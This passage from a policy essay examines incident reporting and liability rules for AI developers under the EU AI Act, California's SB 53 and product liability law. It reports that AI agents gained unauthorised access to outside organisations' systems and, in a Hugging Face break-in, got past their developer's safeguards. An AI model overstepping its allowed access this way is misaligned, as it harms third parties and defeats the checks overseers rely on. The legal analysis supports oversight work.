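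The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The July attack involved both an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. If the exemption depends on whether the model is on the market, a developer could have to file a report for one agent but not for another in the same attack. But Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks that arise from developing a model as well as from using it, which suggests that work done before release still matters under the Act.

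The Commission is acting as if the Act applies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. A recent Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations without permission. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, says the AI Office sent both companies formal questions after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, so the Commission did not have to choose between safety and security.

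In another case, involving the software distribution service RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office but had not filed a formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Companies have some reason to report when in doubt, because the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of fault, according to the law firm network act legal in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

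In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also recommends that California make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

The Office of Emergency Services fairly objects that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. If developers had to report every stolen password, the few reports that matter would be hard to find. But a state could avoid that problem and still require reports of two further events: the theft of a frontier model's weights, and unauthorised access by a developer's agents to somebody else's computers. Neither report would need to wait for an injury, and a developer can recognise both events without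 first deciding whether they are matters of safety or of security.

### Why medical devices needed a second set of rules

American medical devices are a precedent against relying on one general duty to manage risk instead of dividing the duties this way. Federal safety rules already covered the devices, and risk can include attacks. But Qi and colleagues conclude that it took guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2014 and an act of Congress in 2022 to get manufacturers to consider security.

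An insulin pump illustrates the reason. An engineer who asks how the pump might fail will think of a blocked tube or a flat battery, and can estimate how often each occurs. The engineer may never ask who could send the pump a false command by radio, because no past failure would lead them to. The 2022 law makes that question hard to avoid by requiring makers of devices that can connect to the internet to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and a list of the software inside.

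AI developers have similarly overlooked security. Qi and colleagues searched the technical report for Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. None of those five uses concerned attacks on AI. A word count is crude evidence, but it fits the history of the devices.

SB 53 names cybersecurity and catastrophic risk in the same list, but the Hugging Face break-in still did not trigger a report because the law set the threshold for harm so high. The precedent supports writing down both duties, but it offers no guidance on how demanding either should be.

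### When a user defeats the safeguards

Fines go to the government. Whether a victim can recover anything depends on liability law, where the involvement of an attacker can make a large difference. An American company might escape liability if a user deliberately defeated its reasonable precautions. It would not have that defense if its triage assistant underestimated a heart attack without anyone manipulating it.

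The defence depends on what counts as reasonable. Qi and colleagues quote the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who found it "unclear what a reasonableness standard should or would look like" for the operational security of AI. That uncertainty can favour developers, who can say they did as well as anyone could.

Published safety plans may gradually give courts a standard for judging whether a company took reasonable care. A company that promised to test its filters against new jailbreaks and then didn't would have trouble calling its precautions reasonable. Keeping the promise would be weaker evidence of reasonable care, since the company wrote it. Only California's attorney general can seek the penalties in SB 53, and legislators gave up liability provisions to get the law passed, according to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. But the law leaves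 other legal duties in place, so an injured person can still bring an ordinary claim.

The break-in at Hugging Face would test this defence in an unusual way, because OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards itself, and its own agents, not an outsider, got past the rest. OpenAI could argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agents would do, but it could not point to a criminal whose choice came between its conduct and the damage.

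European law may be stricter on a company whose safeguards fail under attack. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which gave member states until 9 December 2026 to adopt it, treats software as a product and makes safety-related cybersecurity a factor in whether a product is defective. If a defect and a third party's act together cause damage, the third party's role does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim. A court would still have to decide whether a model is defective because a skilled user can get around its refusals, when every developer's model has the same weakness.
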